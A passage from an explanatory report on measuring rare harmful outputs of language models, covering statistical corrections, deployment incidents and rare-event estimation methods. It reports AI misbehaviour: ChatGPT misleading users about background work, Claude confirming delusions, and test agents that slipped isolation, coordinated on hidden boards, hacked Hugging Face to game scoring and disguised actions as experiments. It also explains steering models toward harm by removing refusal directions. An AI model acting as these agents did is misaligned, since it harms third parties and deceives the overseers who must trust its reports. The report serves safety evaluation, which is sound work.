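Here m is the number of trials in each cluster, and ρ measures how strongly outcomes within a cluster are correlated. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. With 25 answers to each of 40 prompts and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 294 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a limit of around 1% instead of 0.3%. Kaur regards this as a rough guide and recommends fitting a model that includes the correlation, such as the Beta model.

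Very small correlations can matter when the clusters are large. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the variance of the risk between prompts in the Beta model, which implies ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). In the example with α = 0.5 and β = 500, ρ is only 0.002, but with 1,000 answers per prompt it triples the variance of an estimate of the average risk.

Failures can also cluster in time. Broadwater mentions shared model state and temporary server faults as possible causes. Suppose a faulty update raises the risk to one in 10,000 on one day in every hundred, and the risk is zero on the other days. The long-run average is one in a million, as before, but at 2.5 billion messages a day we should expect 250,000 incidents on the bad day and none on the other 99. Developers who tested on an ordinary day would find nothing. The average would also be a poor guide to how many staff they need to handle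 incidents.

### Retries

People often ask again after a refusal, and software built on a model may retry automatically. A count of messages already includes these retries, but a count of users or tasks doesn't. If a million people each send one request with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, we should expect 100 incidents. If each of them tries up to five times and stops after a harmful answer, we should expect about 500.

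Retries also change the mix of prompts. Users have more reason to repeat a request the model refused than one it answered, so requests the model tends to refuse become a larger share of all messages. An average risk measured on first attempts could therefore be too low for all traffic.

The outcome of one attempt is also evidence about the next attempt with the same prompt. In the Beta model, after k failures in n answers, the prompt's risk has the distribution Beta(α + k, β + n − k). In the running example, if a prompt fails on its first answer, the expected risk of sending it again is 1.5/501.5, or about 0.3%, which is three times the average. After 1,000 harmless answers and no failures, the expected risk is 0.5/1,500.5, or about one in 3,000.

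### Long agent runs

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or sending emails. A single run can contain thousands of actions, and each could be harmful. If a run has 1,000 independent actions and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful, about 1% of runs will contain at least one harmful action. A million such runs would contain about 10,000 harmful actions.

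Independence is a less plausible assumption for the actions in one agent run than for separate conversations. Actions in the same run share instructions, files and earlier mistakes, so an agent that has misunderstood its task may do the same harmful thing repeatedly. If each bad run contained 50 harmful actions, the 10,000 harmful actions would fall in only 200 runs. The expected number of harmful actions would be the same, but far fewer users would be affected, and each would probably suffer more damage.

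A benchmark can therefore report very different numbers for the same behaviour. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) withholds critical evidence from agents and checks whether they take an unsafe action anyway. It reports both the share of 300 tasks in which an agent acted unsafely under at least one tested condition and the average share of conditions per task in which it did so. For one model, GPT-6-Luna, the benchmark covers about ten conditions per task. An agent that acted unsafely in one condition out of ten on every task would score 100% on the first measure and 10% on the second. These conditions are separate trials, but the same choice of unit arises when counting unsafe steps within one long run.

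### Why severity needs its own measure

An incident count treats every failure as equal. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored the answers of 21 open models to factual questions on a scale from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of the questions, but DeepSeek's errors were more often severe. Wang describes this with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

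log₁₀(number of errors of severity m or more) = a − b · m

A smaller b means severe errors are more common relative to mild ones. Wang estimates b at 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. In the upper part of the scale, where the formula applies, the number of errors falls by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral with each additional point of severity.

The exact values of b are sensitive to the scoring method. The automatic judges agreed with each other only moderately, and collapsing the nine possible scores into five levels changed the ranking of the models almost completely. It seems much safer to conclude that models with the same error rate can differ in how bad their errors are, because human raters also found many pairs of models that did.

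Wang tested whether developers could use the formula to predict rare severe errors from counts of common mild ones, using errors on easy questions to predict severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for only four of the 21 models, and they were too low for 17.

For failures with a known cost, developers can multiply each type's probability by its cost and add up the results. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, does this for ordinary failures but leaves the most severe types out of the sum. A severity score and an amount of money have no common unit, so adding them would produce a meaningless number. A simple count of failures is also misleading because it gives every failure equal weight. Suppose that 2.5 billion messages a day produce 250,000 wrong publication dates and 2.5 sets of usable weapon instructions.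 Halving the number of wrong dates would nearly halve the total but barely improve safety.

For irreversible harm, the chance of even one incident may matter more than the average number of incidents per day. At about 900 billion messages a year, a failure with a probability of one in a trillion per message has about a 60% chance of happening at least once in a year. Reducing that chance to 1% would require lowering the probability per message to about one in 90 trillion.

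## What do records from deployed systems show?

When a deployed model gives a bad answer, its developer can usually read the conversation but can't tell from it how probable the answer was. The answer may have been unlikely for that prompt, or common for a prompt that users rarely send. It may also have come from a systematic fault that raised the risk for many prompts but looked rare because it affected only part of the traffic or because few people reported it.

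### Running the conversation again

The most direct test is to give the same system the same conversation up to the bad answer and sample many new answers.

| Explanation | Reruns of the same conversation | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Rare draw | Almost always normal | May carry a similar small risk |
| Rare prompt | Fail often | Mostly normal |
| Systematic fault | Fail more than usual until engineers fix the fault | Many unrelated ones fail too |

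A single repeat in a few reruns is strong evidence that the answer was not a rare event. If its probability were one in a million, the chance of getting another like it in ten reruns would be about one in 100,000. A thousand clean reruns would rule out a probability above about 0.3%, unless engineers had already repaired a fault. The test therefore works only if the developer can restore the model version, standing instructions, settings and server software in use at the time, which outsiders can rarely do.

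Very small differences in the input can make a rerun unreliable. In *Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test*, a developer describes asking one of Google's Gemini models to mark the objects in a photograph at temperature 0. Three objects were missing from 80% of the scans, but the developer had not seen this in 15 to 20 earlier runs of what looked like the same prompt. With an 80% failure rate, the chance of 15 clean runs would be about 3 in 100 billion, so something must have changed. The developer attributed the failures to a space at the end of the prompt. This is one person's account, but it shows how an output that looks rare can be the normal response to a slightly different input.

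Reruns measure how likely an answer was but don't explain why. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has proposed a longer list of questions for incidents involving AI agents. According to The Decoder, the questions include what conditions the incident occurred under, which safeguards were active, and whether investigators can trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs.

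### Users at risk and replies that fail

Some published rates measure how often users are in a risky situation, which is easily confused with how often the model responds badly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often three such situations came up in ChatGPT. We can convert these rates into counts using the figure of more than 800 million weekly users from Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) and the 2.5 billion messages a day that OpenAI had reported three months earlier.

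| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Users per week | Share of messages | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 250,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 1.25 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 750,000 |

The message counts assume that OpenAI counted messages the same way both times. The categories overlap, so the rows don't add up to a total. For suicide, OpenAI's user count includes only explicit signs, while its message count also includes implicit ones.

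OpenAI reports only relative changes in the number of bad replies. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. How many bad replies remain depends on how common they were before the update. If ChatGPT had previously mishandled 10% of the messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, a 65% fall would leave about 44,000 bad replies a day, compared with about 440 if it had mishandled 0.1%.

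OpenAI publishes absolute scores from its tests, but these don't show how often its models fail in ordinary traffic, because OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to make them fail. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met the guidelines 91% of the time. The relative improvements also differ between the tests and production. For psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell by 89% in the tests, from 73% to 8%, and by 65% in production. For suicide and self-harm, it fell by 61% in the tests, slightly less than in production.

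The detectors make errors, which matter a great deal for situations this rare. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Detectors can also miss cases because, according to OpenAI, signs of risk are sometimes subtle and spread over several messages. The standard for a bad reply is uncertain too, since clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

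### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

A study from Anthropic comes closer to measuring what the model does. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The ratings ran from "none" to "severe" for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe potential to distort beliefs, such as Claude confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information, in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,140. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study, gives the severe rates for value judgements and actions as about one in 2,100 and one in 6,000 conversations, respectively.

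The study measured the user's situation separately. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. That is about four times the rate of severe belief distortion, so quoting it as a failure rate would greatly overstate how often the model fails. The categories for values and actions fall between measuring the user's situation and measuring model failure, because they depend heavily on how much the user hands over to the model.

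Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for belief distortion. They assume the 100 million figure and don't give Claude's real daily volume, so the only firm count is the one within their sample.

These cases seem to reflect the particular conversations rather than chance alone. In one group of severe cases, Claude kept endorsing a user's belief in a conspiracy against them over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. If each endorsement had been an independent one-in-a-million event, even two in one conversation would be extremely unlikely, so something in those conversations must have made the behaviour common. Sharma and colleagues found that users often sought and built on the distortions, and that most groups of such conversations escalated. The risk also depended strongly on the subject. Moderate or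 severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the traffic.

More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated severe would still fall within one level. An earlier filter removed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. It also removed conversations with malicious users, so the study doesn't measure how often Claude helps people who want to do harm.

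### Failures that users like

Another way to find failures is to search for unhappy users. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in such conversations as in others. Sheahan doesn't report the underlying rate, so the doubling could be from one in a million to two in a million or from 10% to 20%.

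Several of Sheahan's examples look like habits. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight messages in a row with the same unnecessary question. When the judges grouped the failures by theme, they also found known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. We would expect this if many of the failures were ordinary tendencies of each model.

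Searching for conversations in which the user's mood worsens tends to miss failures that please the user. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. A user whose delusion Claude has just confirmed may leave the conversation happy. Sheahan's judges found some problems that users seemed not to notice, but only in conversations that the mood search had already picked out. Complaints and ratings are therefore a poor way to estimate how often such failures occur.

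### When servers change the probabilities

Tests measure a model running on particular hardware and software. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude behave differently from the model its developers had tested. InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's postmortem.

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts.
- A misconfiguration of some servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25–28 August, and of Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
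- A change to the code that selects tokens exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The output corruption is the issue most directly relevant to residual probability. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, another summary of Anthropic's account, reports that the servers occasionally gave high probability to the wrong tokens. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The fault had raised the probability of these tokens, so sampling them was no longer unlikely, but someone who saw only one such answer might reasonably have thought the model had sampled an improbable token by chance.

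The compiler bug affected a later step called top-k selection, in which the program can restrict its choice to the k most probable tokens before drawing one. An approximate method finds these tokens faster. If this step returns the wrong tokens, the program can write something improbable even when the network has computed every probability correctly, so testing the network alone would not reveal the problem.

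The routing error shows how a widespread fault can look like unrelated, random failures. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong servers was likely to be sent there again, and some people had repeated trouble while others had none. InfoQ quotes Anthropic's explanation that each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the error began.

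The 16% is the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, not the share that got bad answers, and none of these accounts mentions an increase in dangerous content. But a fault in a small part of the traffic could easily account for most of the total risk. Suppose a model has a one in a million risk of some harmful output, and a fault raises the risk to one in 1,000 for 0.8% of requests. The average risk rises to about nine in a million, and the fault causes nearly nine-tenths of the expected incidents. Even developers who had measured the original risk accurately would underestimate the real rate ninefold.

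Deployed behaviour can also change when the servers compute everything correctly. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its programming tool to three product changes and confirmed that the API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude, was unaffected. In one of these changes, which Willison (2026) quotes in detail, Anthropic meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The model had not changed, but the bug gave it a different prompt from the one its developers intended.

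### Gemini's message to a student

One of the best-known unwanted responses came from Google's Gemini in November 2024. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports that a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini for homework about the challenges facing ageing adults. After a series of ordinary answers, it called him "a burden on society" and ended with "Please die. Please."

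Google told CBS News that large language models can sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. It told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that this appeared to be an isolated incident specific to one conversation, and that it was preventing further sharing or continuation of the chat while it investigated. Neither statement gives a cause or how often Gemini produced a similar answer when Google reran the conversation. "Non-sensical" also describes the message poorly, since it was fluent, coherent and addressed to the reader. As with other fluent harmful text, the model probably gave most of the words a fairly high probability once it had begun the message.

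It is still unknown how likely the hostile response was to begin. Google may have meant that the prompt was rare when it said "specific to this conversation", and some evidence from users supports that reading. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that people who continued the shared conversation two days later received more hostile drafts. One user reported that the problem occurred "pretty often" when the message ended with a space, but went away after a short wait or on another account.

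This evidence is weaker than it looks because the people who continued the chat did so with the hostile message already in Gemini's input, rather than rerunning the original question. A model that has just written abuse is more likely to write more of it, whether or not the first instance was a fluke. The recoveries after a wait or a change of account could be due to a temporary server problem, an intervention by Google, or chance. We think a rare prompt is a somewhat more likely explanation for the original message than a one-in-a-million draw, but Google would need to rerun the conversation from before that message to find out.

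We also can't work out a rate from this single case, because we don't know how many conversations Gemini has had or how many similar messages went unreported. This one became public because the student's sister posted it on Reddit. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists two reports for it, but both are about the same message.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

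An incident in July 2026 had a very different pattern. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The test used many AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found a way to communicate, and hundreds broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives enough detail to compare rates calculated with several denominators.

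| Group | Number of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | At most about 3.5% |
| Agents that used the shared message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

The figure in the top row assumes at least 20,000 launches, since OpenAI withheld the exact number. Even if it had launched 100,000 agents, the share that joined would be about one in 140. Among the agents already active on the board when the attack began, joining was the normal response.

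METR's account of the conditions helps explain this. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. Their search led them to a shared software store, where they noticed each other's activity and began leaving messages. Many came to believe that breaking into Hugging Face would help them fool the scoring system. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Participation rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could get in.

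OpenAI also came close to repeating the conditions by accident when it erased an earlier message board on 6 July, while fixing a related problem, and restarted the tests the next day. Within about a day, the new agents were communicating again. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about this channel started another one, which became the main board. Behaviour that returns so quickly under similar conditions is very unlikely to be a low-probability outcome. OpenAI's agents had also been using unsanctioned boards in training since May, so the models may have learned the behaviour there.

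However, the 700 attackers amount to far fewer than 700 independent pieces of evidence, because they read each other's messages, took assignments from each other and followed up the same discoveries. If the agent that found the way in had failed, most of the others might never have attacked Hugging Face. The records therefore show that agents on the board readily joined an attack, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such an attack would begin.

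The percentages don't apply to ordinary ChatGPT users either. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual filters against hacking. The counts are also approximate, because METR had to use AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and because about 7% contained actions that the attacking agents had falsified as experiments.

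The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described unexpected failures that pre-deployment tests had not captured. They occurred during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. OpenAI notes that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Repeating a short task thousands of times will not reveal behaviour that appears only after hours of work, so a test can miss a failure that is common in real use.

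### Did the response cause harm?

Records of bad responses seldom show that anyone was injured. The 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent may have been in that state before they opened the program, and some may have received useful help. OpenAI's figure doesn't measure how many got better or worse because of what ChatGPT wrote. The CBS News article mentions a lawsuit in which the mother of a 14-year-old boy alleged that a chatbot from another company, Character.AI, had encouraged him to kill himself. A case like this depends on what would have happened without the chatbot, which a transcript alone can't establish.

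Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs within the conversation that a distortion had taken hold. For beliefs, the sign was usually that the user had acted on a false one. For actions, it was often regret, as when users sent a message that Claude had drafted and later wrote that "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), or about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample.

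They consider these rates likely lower bounds, because a person who regrets following Claude's advice has little reason to return and say so. The narrow intervals account only for sample size, not for people who never returned or for classifier errors. The rates also don't establish that Claude caused the false beliefs, since many of these users arrived with suspicions that Claude then confirmed.

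The causes of trends in deployment records are hard to identify. In conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate or severe distortion potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them. The mix of people who submit feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more and brought it more personal problems.

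## How can the probability be estimated for a single prompt?

Measuring a one-in-a-million query risk to within about 10% by direct sampling takes roughly 100 million answers. Researchers have therefore adapted methods from statistics and physics that need fewer answers. Most of these methods deliberately make harmful answers more common, then correct the estimate to account for the change.

### Importance sampling

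Importance sampling draws answers from a proposal model, which gives harmful answers more often than the target model, the one whose risk we want to know. Let p(x) be the target model's probability of response x to the prompt, and q(x) the proposal model's. Multiplying and dividing each term of the query risk by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

query risk = Σₓ p(x) · h(x) = Σₓ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

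The right-hand side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x) over responses drawn from the proposal model. We can therefore draw k responses from that model and compute

estimate = (1/k) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The weight w corrects for the oversampling. If the proposal model gives a particular harmful answer 500 times as often as the target model, each occurrence counts as 1/500. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the procedure equals the true query risk.

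Suppose a target model has only three possible responses to a prompt and a query risk of 0.001. The table compares two proposal models that each give a harmful answer half the time.

| Response | Target model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.4999 | 0.0016 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 2.0 |

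We expect 50 of 100 answers from the good proposal model to be harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.002, and refusals add nothing because h is zero for them, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001. The number of harmful answers varies by about 5 from run to run, which gives a relative error of about 10%. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 answers to reach the same relative error.

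The poor proposal model almost never gives answer B. In 99% of runs of 100 answers, B doesn't appear and the estimate is about 0.0008, which is 20% too low. In most of the remaining runs, B appears once, which adds 2/100 and raises the estimate to about 0.021, or 21 times the true value. The average over all runs is still 0.001, but a developer who runs the procedure once will most likely get an estimate that is too low and see no sign of the error in the data.

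If the poor proposal model could never give B, the estimate would settle at 0.0008 however many answers we drew. The proposal model must therefore be able to give every harmful answer that the target model can give. Two language models with the same vocabulary normally meet this condition because the softmax gives every token some probability. But if the proposal model gives a harmful answer a probability of 10⁻³⁰, we will almost certainly never draw it, and the estimate will miss it just as if the probability were zero.

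Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Dividing by the square of the true query risk gives

relative variance = (1/k) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

where r is the proposal model's chance of giving a harmful answer. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two models differ in their mix of harmful answers, and it is zero when the proportions are identical. Both proposal models in the example have an r of 0.5, but χ² is zero for the good one and about 200 for the poor one. The poor one therefore needs about 40,000 answers for a 10% relative error, compared with 100 for the good one. Making a model more harmful is not enough, because it also has to be harmful in the same ways as the target model.

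Long answers make this harder, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios p/q for all its tokens. If each token of a 200-token answer is 5% more likely under the target model than under the proposal model, the answer's weight is about 17,000.

Importance sampling also doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. In the example with the good proposal model, a refusal has 1,000 times the weight of a harmful answer. If the judge wrongly flags one of the roughly 50 refusals, the estimate jumps from 0.001 to about 0.021. Over many runs, a judge that flags one refusal in 1,000 would double the average estimate, as it would in direct sampling.

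### Steering a model toward harm

Angell and colleagues build their proposal model by steering the target model. The difference between the target model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse less often. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers but also moves the proposal model further from the target model, which makes the importance weights more variable.

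They use two techniques to keep the models close. The first is mixing, in which each token comes from a blend of the two models' probabilities:

q_mix = (1 − α) · q_steered + α · p

Since q_mix is at least α · p, each token multiplies the weight by at most 1/α, which is 10 when α is 0.1.

The second is switching, where the steered model writes the first few tokens and the target model writes the rest. After the switch, the two probabilities are identical, so later tokens don't change the weight. This suits models whose safety training mainly affects the opening of an answer. In the earlier example, the target model opens with "Sure" 0.1% of the time and then gives the instructions in 90% of cases. Suppose the steered model opens with "Sure" half of the time and the target model then takes over. About 45% of answers will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.002, so the estimate is 0.0009, which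 is the correct value.

Angell and colleagues then have to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. The ideal proposal model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target model:

q_opt(x) = p(x) · h(x) / query risk

Every weight would then equal the query risk, and a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can normally sample from this distribution, so Angell and colleagues look for the settings that come closest to it in KL divergence. They draw a batch of answers using random settings, then score each candidate setting on that batch by

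score = −(1/k) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ) · log q_setting(xᵢ)

The weights here use the probabilities of the model that generated the batch. A setting gets a lower, better score if it gives high probability to the harmful answers that the target model is most likely to give. Statisticians call this the cross-entropy method. Scoring another setting takes fairly little compute because it requires no new answers, only one pass through the network for each existing answer. Angell and colleagues tuned the settings on 10% of the StrongREJECT requests and used the single best combination for all of them.

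With 1,000 answers per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from directly sampling 10,000. They report an overall saving of 10- to 20-fold and say 500 answers are enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for hallucination and for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. On 20 leading but innocent questions for each trait, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

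The comparison is weak for low probabilities. A request with a risk of one in 10,000 produces on average only one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so the direct estimate is itself very rough, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which it was zero. Their estimates far below one in 10,000 therefore have no independent check. The saving counts only the answers sampled for each request, not the work of building and tuning the proposal model.

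### Training a model to fail

Tuning a steered model requires at least a few harmful answers, which are hard to get when the behaviour is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the target model to produce the event, and use that copy as the proposal model. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, uses a training signal that is separate from the definition of the event. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the training signal could reward any attempt to issue a delete command. Some of these attempts would not count as the event, but they would only waste samples. A signal that left out one way of deleting data would be worse, because the proposal model might rarely delete data that way, and any answers that did would get huge weights.

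A penalty limits how far the proposal model moves from the original model, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty's strength according to how much the importance weights vary. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't show whether the proposal model misses a type of failure entirely.

They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, such as whether particular tokens appear in the output. For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 answers per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷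 fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across the events. That is precise enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not from one in five million. Usable weapon instructions are also much harder to define than the presence of a token, and a good training signal for them may be harder to find.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

The weighted ensemble method needs no proposal model at all. Researchers developed it in the 1990s to simulate how proteins bind to each other, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models in October 2026. It works on many partial responses at once:

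1. Start N empty responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Extend each one by a few tokens, sampled from the target model as usual.
3. Sort the partial responses into groups that seem similarly likely to end in harm.
4. Give each group about the same number of places, copying responses in small groups and dropping some from large ones. Share each group's total weight equally among its places.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

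Suppose there are ten partial responses, each with a weight of 0.1. Nine have begun to refuse and one has begun to comply. If the method keeps five responses in each group, the compliant response becomes five copies with a weight of 0.02 each, and five refusals remain with a weight of 0.18 each, so the weights still sum to 1. If two of the five compliant copies end in harmful answers and none of the refusals do, the estimate is 0.04. Each further split reduces the weight of the copies, so repeated splitting lets the method follow paths of very low probability.

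The estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped. Consider a partial response with weight w in a group that has total weight W and n places. The algorithm fills each place by picking a response with probability w/W and gives it a weight of W/n. The expected total weight of this response's copies is therefore

n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w

which is the weight it had before. Good grouping matters only because it reduces the variance. Liu and colleagues found that a harm score tells them little about a response that is only a few words long. Early on, they therefore group responses by the model's internal activations, and they switch to the harm score once there is more text to judge.

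They first tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, by estimating how often it would produce a toxic continuation of a story about a girl and a cabinet. About a million direct samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues then ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. One rival method was twisted sequential Monte Carlo, described in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). It also grows many partial responses in parallel and copies the promising ones, but it first requires training a function to predict how a partial response will turn out. We calculated the last row of the table from the reference rate.

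| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation of one run (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, activations then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 |

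Direct sampling would need 2.16 times as many samples to match the first row. For other ways of using the activations, the factors were 2.02 and 1.01, so the benefit depends on how the activations are used. The method did worse than direct sampling when it used the toxicity score alone or random groups. By the same calculation, both rival methods also did worse than direct sampling.

Even in the best case, the standard deviation was larger than the rate, so one run could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The means in the table also don't show which method is most accurate. After 40 runs, each mean has a standard error of at least 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the reference value is uncertain by more than a quarter because it comes from only about 13 toxic stories.

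The second test used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target model and 1,024 samples per run. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Subject | Reference rate | Weighted ensemble | Angell and colleagues | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Expected spread of direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% ± 0.52 | 1.79% ± 0.63 | 1.18% ± 0.54 | ± 0.50 |
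| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% ± 0.76 | 2.13% ± 0.72 | 0.79% ± 0.42 | ± 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07 | 0.57% ± 0.13 | 0 | ± 0.16 |

The weighted ensemble came closest to the reference on all three subjects. But these rates are not very low, and direct sampling could have measured the first two about as precisely with the same number of answers. The weighted ensemble seems to have a real advantage only for illegal goods, where its standard deviation was less than half what we would expect from direct sampling. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

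These results also seem to conflict with those of Angell and colleagues, whose estimates agreed well with direct sampling for the same model and benchmark. Liu and colleagues ran their own version of the method on a few selected prompts, and different tuning may explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy at least suggests that a steered proposal model can be fragile when someone other than its inventors sets it up.

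### Logit Path Extrapolation

Another method from 2026, Logit Path Extrapolation, uses a less safe variant of the target model but doesn't reweight the answers. Its developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a variant with the refusal direction removed. They sampled from a series of blends of the two:

blended logits = α · (target logits) + (1 − α) · (variant logits)

The model is the unsafe variant at α = 0 and the target model at α = 1. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, as long as the rate is below about 50%. They therefore measure the rate at values of α where compliance is common, fit a line to its logarithm and extend the line to α = 1.

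Suppose that 30 of 100 answers comply at α = 0.6 and 3 of 100 at α = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold for each step of 0.1, so extending the line to α = 1 gives a rate of 3 in 100,000. Detecting a rate that low by direct sampling would take tens of thousands of answers. But the estimate is very sensitive to chance. If 5 answers instead of 3 had complied at α = 0.7, it would be about 23 in 100,000, nearly eight times as high. The developers reduce this sensitivity by using more points, in steps of 0.05. They first find the starting point with ten answers per step, then collect up to 100 per step until they reach a blend at which no sampled answer complies.

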